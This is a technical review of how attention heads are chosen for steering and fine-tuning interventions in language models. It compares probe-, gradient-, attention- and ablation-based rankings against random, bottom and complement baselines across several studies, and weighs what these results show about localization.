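# Testing attention-head selection criteria: random baselines and the stability of head rankings

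## Head-ranking criteria and the three tests they face

An attention head is one of the parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Heads move information between positions in a text, so the model can use other words when it processes a given word. LLaMA-7B, which is used in many of the experiments on this topic, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all.

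Many methods change a model's behaviour by acting on a small share of its attention heads. Researchers add a vector to the heads' outputs, rescale or remove those outputs, or train a few new parameters at those heads. They choose the heads by scoring every head in the model and keeping the K with the highest scores. The scoring rule is the selection criterion, and the chosen heads are the top-K set.

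Adding vectors at 48 heads chosen by their scores may make a model more truthful, but this does not show that the scoring helped, because adding them at 48 other heads might have done the same.

### What a head computes and where an intervention enters

A language model keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer adds something to it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave attention heads their standard form. From the running vectors, a head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all available positions, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

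$$z_h = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, the weights $a_j$ are the head's attention, and $z_h$ is its output.

The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix, the output projection. If we cut that matrix into blocks $W_h$, one per head, the multiplication becomes a sum:

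$$x' = x + \sum_h W_h z_h$$

where $x$ is the running vector before the attention step and $x'$ the one after it. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) writes out the short proof that the two forms are equal. The sum form is what makes talk of single heads sensible, since each head adds its own vector to the running state.

Additive interventions usually act between the attention step and the projection. Replacing $z_h$ with $z_h + \alpha v_h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, adds $\alpha W_h v_h$ to the running state. In LLaMA-7B, a head's output has 128 dimensions and the running state has 4,096, so an edit at one head can move the state only within a 128-dimensional subspace. The choice of heads therefore determines which directions the edit can move the state in, and at which layers. If the added vectors are constant, the edits to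 a layer's heads sum to one constant vector added to the running state.

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, describe a common scheme with two steps:

1. Score every head with some function $S(h)$ and keep the K highest.
2. Compute or train an offset vector for each of those heads, and add it whenever the model runs.

K varies a good deal between papers. Li and colleagues, whose method is the running example below, used 48 heads in LLaMA-7B. Yin and colleagues used 32 in a model of the same size for their main comparisons, and Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used 16. This difference alone means the papers' results are not directly comparable.

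### Five families of criteria

**Probe accuracy.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a head's output. For truthfulness it takes the form

$$p_h = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_h \cdot z_h)$$

and $S(h)$ is the share of validation examples that the probe classifies correctly. A high score means that a linear classifier can tell true answers from false ones by looking at this head alone. It does not mean that the rest of the model makes any use of the difference. *COMPASS* (2026) presses this objection with results on mathematics problems, where steering the heads that best decoded correctness brought little or no improvement and sometimes did harm. Its alternative score measures how far a head's contribution shifts the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities.

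**The norm of learned scaling factors.** LoFiT, the method of Yin and colleagues, multiplies each number in a head's output by a trainable factor:

$$z_h \leftarrow (1 + A_h) \odot z_h, \qquad S(h) = \lVert A_h \rVert$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The pretrained weights stay frozen while the factors train on at most 500 labelled examples, with a penalty that drives many factors towards zero. Heads rank higher the more training rescaled their outputs. Yin and colleagues also ranked heads by the size of trained offset vectors, but this worked less well. They suspect that scaling overfits less because it can only amplify or suppress what the head already produces. Since the factors start from random values, the ranking may depend on the seed of the fitting run. A criterion computed directly from a fixed model avoids this dependence.

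**The gradient of the loss with respect to a head mask.** Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is absent. Their score is the average sensitivity of the loss $L$ (the model's error on an example) to that variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| z_h^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial z_h} \right|$$

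In the second expression, $z_h$ is the head's output after projection. A large score means that scaling the head down slightly would change the loss a lot. Without the absolute value, examples on which the head helps would cancel examples on which it hurts. Michel and colleagues also divide the scores by their norm within each layer, so a head's place in the overall ranking depends partly on the other heads in its layer. Scoring all the heads takes one forward and one backward pass per example.

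The derivative saves computation, but it describes a tiny change, while removing a head is a large one. The score also does not reflect how a head produces its output. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that a head with sharply focused attention and one with diffuse attention can receive similar scores.

**The measured effect of ablation.** Ablation replaces a head's output with zero, its average, or a value from another prompt. The direct way to score a head is to run the model with and without it and compare some measurement $m$:

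$$S(h) = \mathbb{E}_x \left| m(x) - m_{\setminus h}(x) \right|$$

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty during fact-checking as $m$, averages the change over 300 validation examples, and keeps the top 100 heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, this would take more than 300,000 runs.

Taking the absolute value of a head's score changes what the ranking means. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of a translation model one at a time, only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and 4 of those improved it. An absolute score ranks those 4 harmful heads alongside the useful ones. Single removals also miss redundancy, because if two heads can do the same work, removing either one alone appears harmless. Gradient scores take less computation than single removals, and Michel and colleagues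 also got better results when they pruned heads in gradient order than in order of measured ablation effects.

**Attention mass on chosen tokens.** For tasks where the model must find something in a long text, researchers often score the attention weights themselves. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, sum the attention that runs from the tokens of a question $Q$ to the tokens of the documents $G$ that hold the answer:

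$$S(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{t \in Q} \sum_{s \in G} a_h(t \to s)\right]$$

A head scores well if most of its attention falls on the right passage while the model processes the question. Some heads attend to that passage regardless of the question, because of its position or content. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, corrects for this by subtracting the attention measured with an uninformative question. Corrections of this kind still leave out the values and the output projection, so the score measures where a head draws information from but not what it adds to the residual stream.

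### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) presents ITI, a method that aims to make a model answer more truthfully. ITI is the most common reference point for later work on head selection. Its data come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, giving 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

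1. Li and colleagues first set the number of heads and the strength of the push. They used 5% of the questions for training and another 5% for validation, 81 questions together, and settled on K = 48 and α = 15.
2. They then split the benchmark into a development half and a test half, and divided the development half 4:1 into training and validation sets.
3. They ran each question-answer pair through the model and recorded every head's output at the last token.
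4. For each head they fitted a probe on the training set and measured its accuracy on the validation set. In LLaMA-7B the best head reached 83.3%, while many heads stayed near the 50% of random guessing.
5. They ranked the heads by validation accuracy and kept the top K.
6. For each of those heads they computed a direction from the whole development half. The version that worked best runs from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones.
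7. During generation they added that direction to the head's output at every new token, scaled by α and by the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
8. Finally they swapped the halves, repeated the ranking and the direction-finding, and pooled the test answers.

The test half is not used to rank the heads or find the directions, but it may not be fully held out from the choice of K and α. The halves cover the whole benchmark, so the 81 tuning questions seem to reappear among the test questions.

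The validation set is also small. Yin and colleagues, who follow the same setup, count 326 training, 82 validation and 407 test questions. The 82 validation questions supply roughly 600 labelled pairs. If those pairs were independent, a probe with 83% accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The real error is probably larger, since answers to the same question resemble each other. Two heads whose probes differ by one percentage point in accuracy could easily swap ranks with a different sample of questions.

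Li and colleagues tested some of their choices on LLaMA-7B. Their main score, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, was 30.5% without intervention and 42.3% with ITI. It was 35.4% when they intervened on all heads and 31.2% when they pushed in random directions. So restricting the edit to selected heads helped, and the direction mattered. But neither comparison replaces the selected heads with the same number of other heads, which would be needed to attribute the improvement to the ranking.

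### Three tests for a criterion

One test is whether the selected heads beat K heads drawn at random, ideally many times, under the same intervention. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used ten random draws for each number of heads k, taken from the same layers that its search had covered. A curve for the selected heads alone cannot separate the effect of good selection from the effect of modifying any k heads at that depth. In all three models, the selected and random curves separated only between 16 and 32 heads. The researchers then fixed k at 32, the smallest value they had tried at which the gap appeared in every model. Because they chose k this way, the validation gap at 32 is partly a product of that choice, and the later evaluation on test data is better evidence.

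*Does the ranking repeat?* A criterion that measures something lasting about a model should rank heads in a similar order when the examples, the wording of the prompt template or the seed changes. Researchers report the stability of the ranking less often than that of the final result. Li and colleagues, for instance, give standard deviations of ITI's scores over five runs, but different lists of heads could produce similar scores. *HydraHead* (2026) examines the ranking produced by a score for importance to long-context retrieval, and reports that this ranking is stable across the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B. This result covers one small model and one kind of task.

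*Do other criteria agree?* If two reasonable scores for the same behaviour pick different heads, at least one score measures something else, or many sets of heads can produce the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared their attention-mass score with an older one that counts how often a head attends most strongly to the token the model is copying into its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top-32 sets shared only 8 heads. Two random sets of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share one on average, so the scores are related but far from interchangeable.

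*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, compares a score based on each head's direct effect on the output logits with a gradient-based score. The two performed about equally well, while a random half of the heads did substantially worse, and the paper concludes that both scores recover essentially the same critical heads. The random comparison supports the selection, but equal performance is weaker evidence of agreement than shared heads, because two different sets of heads could work equally well. Only a count of the heads the two sets share can rule that out.

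### The practical claim and the localization claim

A paper that selects heads may claim that an intervention works better at these heads than at others (the practical claim) or that the behaviour is located in these heads (the localization claim). The practical claim is enough for someone who wants a more truthful chatbot, but someone who hopes to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads needs the localization claim to hold, because otherwise a change elsewhere in the model could alter the behaviour undetected.

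Wang and Veitch describe meanings of "localization" that range from the weak claim that some edit at a location changes the behaviour, which any successful edit shows trivially, to the strong claim that the location is unique, or at least necessary. They think there could be useful meanings in between, but none that would apply to a location that does no better than a random one. Failing the random-head comparison would therefore count against both the practical claim and localization, at least for the intervention tested. Passing it supports the practical claim but leaves localization open, since the selected heads may simply be convenient places to intervene.

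Results from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, suggest that one can know a good place to edit a fact without knowing where the model stores it. They studied MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that sit alongside attention in each transformer layer, rather than heads. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the words naming a subject, restores the model's internal state at chosen layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Across 652 facts in the model GPT-J, edits at layer 6 had an average success score of 99%, but success there had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how strongly tracing placed the fact at that layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success across layers, and adding the tracing result raised this by 0.1 percentage points.

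Researchers disagree about whether it matters which heads are selected. Yin and colleagues argue that it does, because offsets trained at the heads LoFiT selects gave higher average accuracy than offsets trained at random heads. Wang and Veitch argue that success at selected heads is little evidence that those heads are special, because random heads often matched the heads ITI selects when they optimized the edit at each location as well as they could.

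## The case that selected heads beat random heads

If a criterion's scores were noise, its top-K heads would be just another random draw. They would beat randomly drawn heads about half the time, and their average advantage over many models and tasks would be close to zero. The case for head selection rests on selected heads beating random ones more often than that. In four studies with different criteria and interventions, selected heads did better in 27 of 31 accuracy comparisons with random heads.

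That count is not a significance test, because several comparisons score the same trained model on two sets of questions. The margins range from less than half a point to about 25 points, and they depend heavily on how each study built its random baseline.

### Offsets trained at five sets of heads

Yin and colleagues ran the early detailed test in 2024. They chose heads in five ways, trained offset vectors at each set, and compared the resulting accuracy. They did this in Gemma-7B (K = 16), Llama 2-7B (K = 32) and Llama 2-13B (K = 48), which is about 3% of the heads in each model, and on three tasks:

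- **TruthfulQA**, in a multiple-choice form where the model scores a point if it gives the one correct answer a higher probability than the three or four false ones.
- **MQuAKE**, where the prompt asks the model to imagine that some fact has changed and then poses a two-step question that depends on the change.
- **CLUTRR**, where the model reads a short story about a family and works out how two of the characters are related.

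Two of the five ways were LoFiT's own criterion and ITI's. Another was to train offsets at every head and keep the heads with the largest ones. A fourth fitted one probe per layer, on the outputs of all its heads together, and took heads from the layers with the best probes. The last was a uniform random draw. Averaged over the three models, the accuracies in percent were:

| How the heads were chosen | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | All tasks |
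|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-probing layers | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Largest trained offsets | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| ITI's probe accuracy | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| LoFiT's scaling factors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

LoFiT's heads beat random heads by 6.4 points on TruthfulQA, 4.9 on MQuAKE and 0.5 on CLUTRR. The margins vary by model. On TruthfulQA the margin was 11.5 points in Llama 2-7B and 2.4 in Llama 2-13B, while on MQuAKE it was 1.5 in the smaller model and 9.1 in the larger. With roughly 800 test questions, the difference between two accuracies near 55% has a standard error of about 2.5 points if we treat the two accuracies as independent. The choice of test questions alone could therefore explain the 2.4-point margin but not the 11.5-point one.

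Random heads also won some comparisons. They beat LoFiT's heads on CLUTRR in Llama 2-13B (90.7% against 89.7%), and they beat ITI's heads on CLUTRR in all three models, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Yin and colleagues write that both criteria did consistently better than random sampling, which is true of each model's average over the tasks but not of every task. Choosing by layer was worse than random on average in two of the three models. In Llama 2-13B it reached only 31.5% on TruthfulQA, against 29.1% for the model with no intervention. This may be because choosing by layer puts the whole edit into one or two layers.

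These margins are small compared with the total improvement. With no intervention, the three models averaged about 38.5% on the three tasks. Offsets at random heads raised this to 69.4%, and offsets at LoFiT's heads raised it to 73.4%. Roughly 31 of the 35 points of improvement therefore required no head selection. The remaining four still matter to someone who wants the most accurate model for a given number of parameters.

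Yin and colleagues do not state how many random sets they drew, and they give no spread for the random results. They set LoFiT's learning rates by grid search for each model and task, and list no separate search for the random heads. If random heads train best at some other rate, the comparison understates how well they can perform. However, Yin and colleagues also tried drawing the same number of heads from every layer, and drawing more heads from the layers that seemed important. Both worked worse than the uniform draw, so the random column in the table reports the best of three schemes. Neither alternative matched the distribution of LoFiT's own heads across layers, as a layer-matched control would.

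### Heads borrowed from another task

LoFiT's heads might beat random ones only because they are easy to train for any task. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained offsets for one task at the heads that LoFiT had selected for another. These borrowed heads are a more demanding comparison than random heads because they also come from the top of a ranking. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, a task's own heads did better than borrowed ones in all three models. The differences were significant in a paired bootstrap test, which resamples the test questions many times to see whether a difference persists. On TruthfulQA, borrowed heads scored up to 10 points lower, and in Llama 2-13B some did worse than random heads. On CLUTRR, which task the heads came from made little difference. Yin and colleagues suggest that this task may be easy enough for the models to learn at almost any heads, which would also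 explain why random heads did so well on it.

This result is stronger evidence against a noisy score than the random comparison is. If LoFiT's scores were noise, the heads it picked for MQuAKE would work as well on TruthfulQA as the heads it picked for TruthfulQA.

However, swapping heads between tasks also changes which layers are edited. Each task's heads cluster in a band of neighbouring layers, the bands differ between tasks in the two Llama models, and sets for different tasks share less than a third of their heads. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from the change of layers. The bootstrap can't rule this out, because it accounts for chance in the test questions but treats the sets of heads as fixed.

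### Training the heads' own weights

Two studies from 2026 train only the weights inside the chosen heads instead of adding offsets to the heads' outputs.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, rank heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each head's weights $\theta_h$. They also give a reason why this should beat a random choice. Suppose that we train only the heads in a set $S$, by gradient descent with very small steps. The weights then move against the gradient, and the chain rule gives the speed at which the loss $L$ falls:

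$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \sum_{h \in S} \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_h} L \right\rVert^2$$

Each head adds its own squared gradient norm to the sum, so the K heads with the largest norms make the loss fall fastest at the start of training. Shi and colleagues also prove that the initial norms stay informative for a while if the gradient changes slowly enough. But the result concerns the training loss under an idealized optimizer, while a practitioner cares about accuracy on new questions after hundreds of steps with a real optimizer.

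They tested this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics, instruction following and coding for 400 to 600 steps. In each run they updated half of the attention heads, either those with the largest gradients, those with the smallest, or a random half. Each cell in the table below gives percent accuracy first on questions like the training data, then on a different benchmark for the same skill.

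| Model and task | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 36.7 / 76.7 | 38.6 / 79.2 | 30.9 / 73.6 |
| 1.7B, instructions | 57.3 / 22.2 | 51.6 / 19.7 | 47.0 / 15.9 |
| 1.7B, coding | 59.5 / 35.2 | 58.5 / 35.6 | 57.8 / 33.9 |
| 4B, mathematics | 56.9 / 86.6 | 53.3 / 83.6 | 50.8 / 84.1 |
| 4B, instructions | 60.7 / 25.6 | 56.3 / 25.3 | 52.5 / 25.4 |
| 4B, coding | 69.8 / 53.0 | 66.7 / 37.9 | 67.1 / 47.0 |

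The top half beat the random half in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and its average margin across all 12 was 2.8 points. The random half won the other three, all in the smaller model, including both mathematics tests. On the second coding benchmark, the 4B model scored 46.3% before any training but only 37.9% after a random half of its heads was trained. A single bad run could explain that drop, and excluding this comparison lowers the average margin to 1.7 points.

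The random half's poor result could come from a single bad run. Shi and colleagues report the top and bottom halves as means over three seeds for generating the training answers, but give one value without a spread for the random half. They also used the same training settings for all three halves and didn't search for a better learning rate for the random heads.

A random half contains, on average, half of the heads in the top half. Because the two arms train many of the same heads, the measured difference understates the gap between high-ranked and other heads. But some of the top half's advantage may come from better layers, because the random arm took half the heads of every layer, whereas the gradient ranking covers the whole model and can favour some layers over others. In a separate check on Qwen3-4B-Base, ranking five candidate layers by gradient norm gave the same order as ranking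 them by how well training worked at each. A random arm with the same number of heads in each layer as the top half would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of layers.

Gradient ranking also depends less on the task than LoFiT's ranking does. Shi and colleagues found that the rankings for mathematics, instruction following and coding were nearly the same, with Spearman correlations (where 1 means an identical order) between 0.88 and 0.96, so the heads selected for one task would mostly be the same as those selected for another. A criterion can apparently beat random selection even when the heads it selects are not specific to the task.

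A much smaller set of heads gave a similar average margin. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, trained 30 heads in LLaMA-2-7B-chat and in Qwen3-8B on three sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions. As the model wrote out its reasoning, they projected each head's output onto the answer-option tokens (A, B, C and so on), converted the result into probabilities, and computed their entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. They called a head "steadfast" if it favoured one option throughout and "wavering" if its entropy stayed high. They expected wavering heads to be better to train, reasoning that a head that already points firmly to the right answer receives little error signal.

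Accuracy in percent after training 30 heads of each kind, and after training the whole model, was:

| Model and dataset | Wavering | Random | Steadfast | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat, CoT-Collection | 69.6 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat, AQUA-RAT | 25.9 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat, arc-cot | 59.0 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, CoT-Collection | 84.9 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
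| Qwen3-8B, AQUA-RAT | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, arc-cot | 80.0 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 |

Wavering heads beat random heads in all six comparisons, by 3.0 to 3.4 points in LLaMA-2-7B-chat but only 0.4 to 1.3 in Qwen3-8B. On all three datasets, training 30 random heads in Qwen3-8B worked better than training the whole model, so choosing heads carefully had little left to add. Zhang and colleagues used identical training settings for every set of heads, so they did not retune for the random ones. They report the variance across random draws, so they made more than one draw, but their main results show a single figure for each random-head condition.

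The evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation is weaker than the evidence for the margin. The entropy of wavering heads fell by an average of 0.098 during training, and that of steadfast heads by 0.012. They take this as confirmation that wavering heads are more adaptable, but steadfast heads start with low entropy by definition, so their entropy had little room to fall.

### Steering without any training

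The largest margins over random heads come from V-Steer, a method with no training step, presented in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. It is for prompts where the user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and should take priority. V-Steer selects heads by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each instruction adds, through a given head, to the logit of the token the model is about to produce. It selects the heads where the user's instruction adds more than the system's. At those heads, before the model starts its answer, V-Steer multiplies the value vectors of the system instruction's tokens by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25.

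The researchers compared several choices of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts in four formats. Averaged over the formats, the model followed the system prompt this often:

| Heads steered | Followed the system prompt | Degenerate output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | not compared |
| All heads not selected | 9.8% | 0.38% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Selected by logit attribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
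| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |

Selected heads beat the random half by 16 to 25 points, depending on the format. One likely reason for the wide gap is that V-Steer applies a fixed multiplication, which cannot compensate for a badly chosen head. Training an offset can partly compensate for a bad choice, and the strongest argument against head selection builds on this.

Steering only the selected heads did no better than steering every head, though it led to fewer breakdowns, in which the model keeps repeating the same phrase. These breakdowns were rare in every condition.

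The description of this ablation does not give the number of random draws or mention any separate tuning of the steering strengths for random heads. The arms may also differ in size, because the random arm always has half of the heads, while the attribution rule flags every head that passes its threshold, separately for each prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, several heads share one set of value vectors, and V-Steer edits the shared values if it flags any head in the group, which enlarges the selected set further. Steering all heads works about as well as steering the selected ones, so a selected set that covered much more than half of the heads would have an advantage over the random half through size alone. A random arm with the same number of edited value vectors on each prompt would rule out this explanation.

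### What bottom and complement arms add

Three of these studies also include an arm that should do badly. A bottom arm intervenes at the K lowest-scoring heads, and a complement arm intervenes at every head outside the selected set. When K is half of the model's heads, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, the two arms are identical. Zhang and colleagues' steadfast heads provide a similar comparison, since they lie at the opposite end of the entropy scale from the wavering heads.

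A complement arm, which edits only the unselected heads, can show how much of an effect is available outside the selected set. A random arm cannot, because a random set usually includes some of the selected heads. In the V-Steer experiment, editing all the unselected heads barely changed the model's behaviour, and editing them along with the selected heads added little further change. The random half therefore probably fell short because it left out some selected heads, not because the unselected heads it included did harm. The complement arm comes closer than a random comparison to showing that the effect is localized in the selected heads, although it does not show that every selected head is needed.

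When K is small, the complement is much larger than the selection. It is impressive if 32 chosen heads outperform the other 992, but editing 992 heads may also have damaged the model. Using the same number of heads in both arms avoids this problem.

Bottom arms are useful for checking that a ranking runs in the right direction. If low-scoring heads did as well as high-scoring ones, the score would have no practical value however good the top heads looked. But beating the bottom heads is weaker evidence than beating random ones. Writing $T$, $R$ and $B$ for the accuracy with top, random and bottom heads, we can split the gap in two:

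$$T - B = (T - R) + (R - B)$$

Only $T - R$ measures whether the selected heads are better than ordinary ones. The other part, $R - B$, measures how much worse the bottom heads are than ordinary ones. A criterion that identified nearly useless heads but could not rank the rest would produce a clear gap between top and bottom even if its top heads were no better than a random draw.

The mathematics results for Qwen3-1.7B show how misleading the full gap between top and bottom heads can be. On questions like the training data, the top half beat the bottom half by 5.8 points, but the random half beat the top half by 1.9, so the whole gap came from the weakness of the bottom heads. Over all 12 comparisons in that study, the top half beat the bottom half every time and random heads 9 times, with average leads of 4.5 and 2.8 points. Similarly, wavering heads beat steadfast ones by 11 points in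 LLaMA-2-7B-chat on arc-cot, but random heads also beat steadfast ones by 7.6.

Shi and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B to follow instructions, but on this model they compared the top half of heads only with the bottom half. The top half reached 69.9% and the bottom half 53.5%, the widest gap between the two halves in their study. Without a random arm, we can't tell how much of the 16.4-point gap comes from good heads at the top rather than bad heads at the bottom. Knowing which heads respond least still has some practical use, for example in deciding which half of a model's heads to leave untrained.

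Bottom heads may also do badly because their gradients are small and they need a higher learning rate. Shi and colleagues checked this by training the bottom half at the standard rate and at two higher ones, up to 2.3 times as high. The higher rates helped in some cases, but the gap to the top half generally remained. The team did not run the same search for the random half, which would have been more relevant to whether selection helps.

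## The case that random heads do as well

None of these studies reports tuning its intervention separately for random heads, so random heads may have done worse partly because the edits did not suit them. Wang and Veitch tested this by searching for the best edit at each set of heads. The selected heads clearly outperformed random heads when every head received ITI's standard vector, but most of that lead disappeared when the edits were optimized.

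### ITI's vectors at selected and random heads

Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions, and set aside 60% of TruthfulQA's questions for training. To score a head, they gave the model a question, a true or false answer and then an unrelated question, and fitted a probe to the head's output at the last token. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and computed ITI's vector for each.

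They then made 16 random draws of 16 heads each. For each draw, they computed vectors for the heads in the same way and had the model generate answers at a range of strengths. Two fine-tuned GPT models graded every answer, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. The main score was the product of the two averages, which penalizes a model that avoids falsehoods by declining to answer.

The selected heads did much better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). ITI's vectors often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness when applied at random heads.

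Ranking the selected set against 16 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06, even if the selected set comes first. The published p-value is smaller, so it must depend on a further assumption, such as that the random sets' scores follow a normal distribution. The gap was still large, and on its own it looks like good evidence that the selected heads have a special connection to truthfulness.

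### The score and the vector share their data

Wang and Veitch point out another explanation. ITI computes a head's score and its vector from the same recorded outputs, so a head with a low score also tends to get a bad vector.

A simplified model shows how strong this link can be. Suppose that a head's average outputs on true and false answers differ by a vector $\delta$, and that single outputs vary around those averages with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions. If the variation is normal and the two kinds of answer are equally common, the best possible linear probe has accuracy

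$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. ITI does not know $\delta$ and has to estimate it from $n$ examples of each kind. Sampling noise adds about $2ds^2/n$ to the squared length of the estimate, so the angle between the estimated direction and the true one satisfies

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2ds^2/n}$$

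Both expressions rise with $\lVert\delta\rVert/s$. With 128 dimensions and 2,000 examples of each kind, a head whose probe reaches 83% accuracy gets a vector with a cosine of 0.98 to the true direction, while at 55% accuracy the cosine is 0.57. At exactly 50%, the two true averages are equal, so the vector is pure noise. Real answers to the same question resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of examples and increases the noise.

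ITI scales each head's steering vector by the spread of the head's outputs, so a noisy vector can still be large. *IDEEA* (2026), which presents a steering method that adapts its vectors to the input, argues that steering heads whose probes do no better than chance adds a direction unrelated to the concept, which makes the model less useful without changing the intended behaviour. *IDEEA* treats this as a reason to steer only the top-K heads, and it is a good reason for anyone using ITI's vectors. But it also means that the comparison with random heads tests each head together with its vector. Random heads may have done worse because they have little influence on truthfulness, or because ITI steered them in the wrong direction.

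A high probe score does not guarantee a useful vector either. The direction that separates correct from incorrect outputs can be easy to estimate and still do harm when added to the model. *COMPASS* applied ITI to 500 mathematics problems, using vectors computed from correct and incorrect answers at the heads with the best probes. Accuracy fell from 40.8% to 23.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-4B.

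### The best edit at each set of heads

To find out whether the heads or the vectors were at fault, Wang and Veitch trained the edits. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), a method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with TruthfulQA's true and false answers as the pairs. For a question $x$ with a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, IPO minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

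where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi_\phi$ the edited model's. The bracket is zero when the edit has raised the true answer's probability, relative to the false one's, by a fixed amount that $\tau$ controls. A moderate target changes the model's preference between the answers without changing everything else it writes.

They first trained an edit with no restriction on heads, by adding a rank-one change to the output projection of each layer. This gave nearly perfect truthfulness and informativeness together, far better than ITI. Li and colleagues had found that ITI worked worse on all heads than on 48, which seemed to support selection. But the better edit worked very well with all the heads, so the earlier result was probably due to ITI's vectors rather than the extra heads.

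They then restricted the edit to a chosen set of heads $S$. In the notation used earlier, the running vector after a layer's attention step becomes

$$x' = x + \sum_h W_h z_h + (a \cdot z)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $z$ is the joined output of all the layer's heads, and training sets both $a$ and the vectors $b_h$. The $b_h$ correspond to ITI's vectors, and $a \cdot z$ sets the strength of the push, which changes from token to token.

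At the 16 probe-selected heads, the trained edit did about as well as the unrestricted one. But trained edits at random heads were often just as effective, even though the same random sets had done poorly with ITI's vectors. A suitable edit to many of those heads could evidently steer the model towards true answers. Without the random baseline, the result at the probe-selected heads would have seemed to confirm that truthfulness resides in them.

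### One head at a time

Sixteen heads might give the optimizer too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and trained a separate edit at each. Five of the 24 did as well as the unrestricted edit, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If several unrelated heads pass the same test, the behaviour does not reside in any one of them, so a successful edit at one head out of 1,024 is not enough to show localization.

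Five out of 24 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 40%. In the whole model, that would mean roughly 90 to 420 heads suffice on their own.

This also helps to explain why random sets of 16 did so well. If 21% of heads suffice alone, and a sufficient head remains sufficient when the edit includes others, a random set of 16 contains at least one such head with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{24}\right)^{16} \approx 0.98$$

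Even at the low end of the interval, the probability is nearly 0.8. The optimizer only has to find the good head and can leave the others almost unchanged.

However, 19 of the 24 heads fell short, so heads were not interchangeable in this experiment. Someone editing only one head would have wanted a way to choose it, and probe accuracy apparently would not have helped, since the successful heads did not score highly on it. A comparison at K = 1 would be a much harder test for random heads than the one at K = 16.

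### Objections to the trained edit

The trained edit varies its strength with the input, whereas ITI adds the same vector at every token. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that they could have used a constant strength, but they chose the more flexible form because they wanted the best possible edit at each location.

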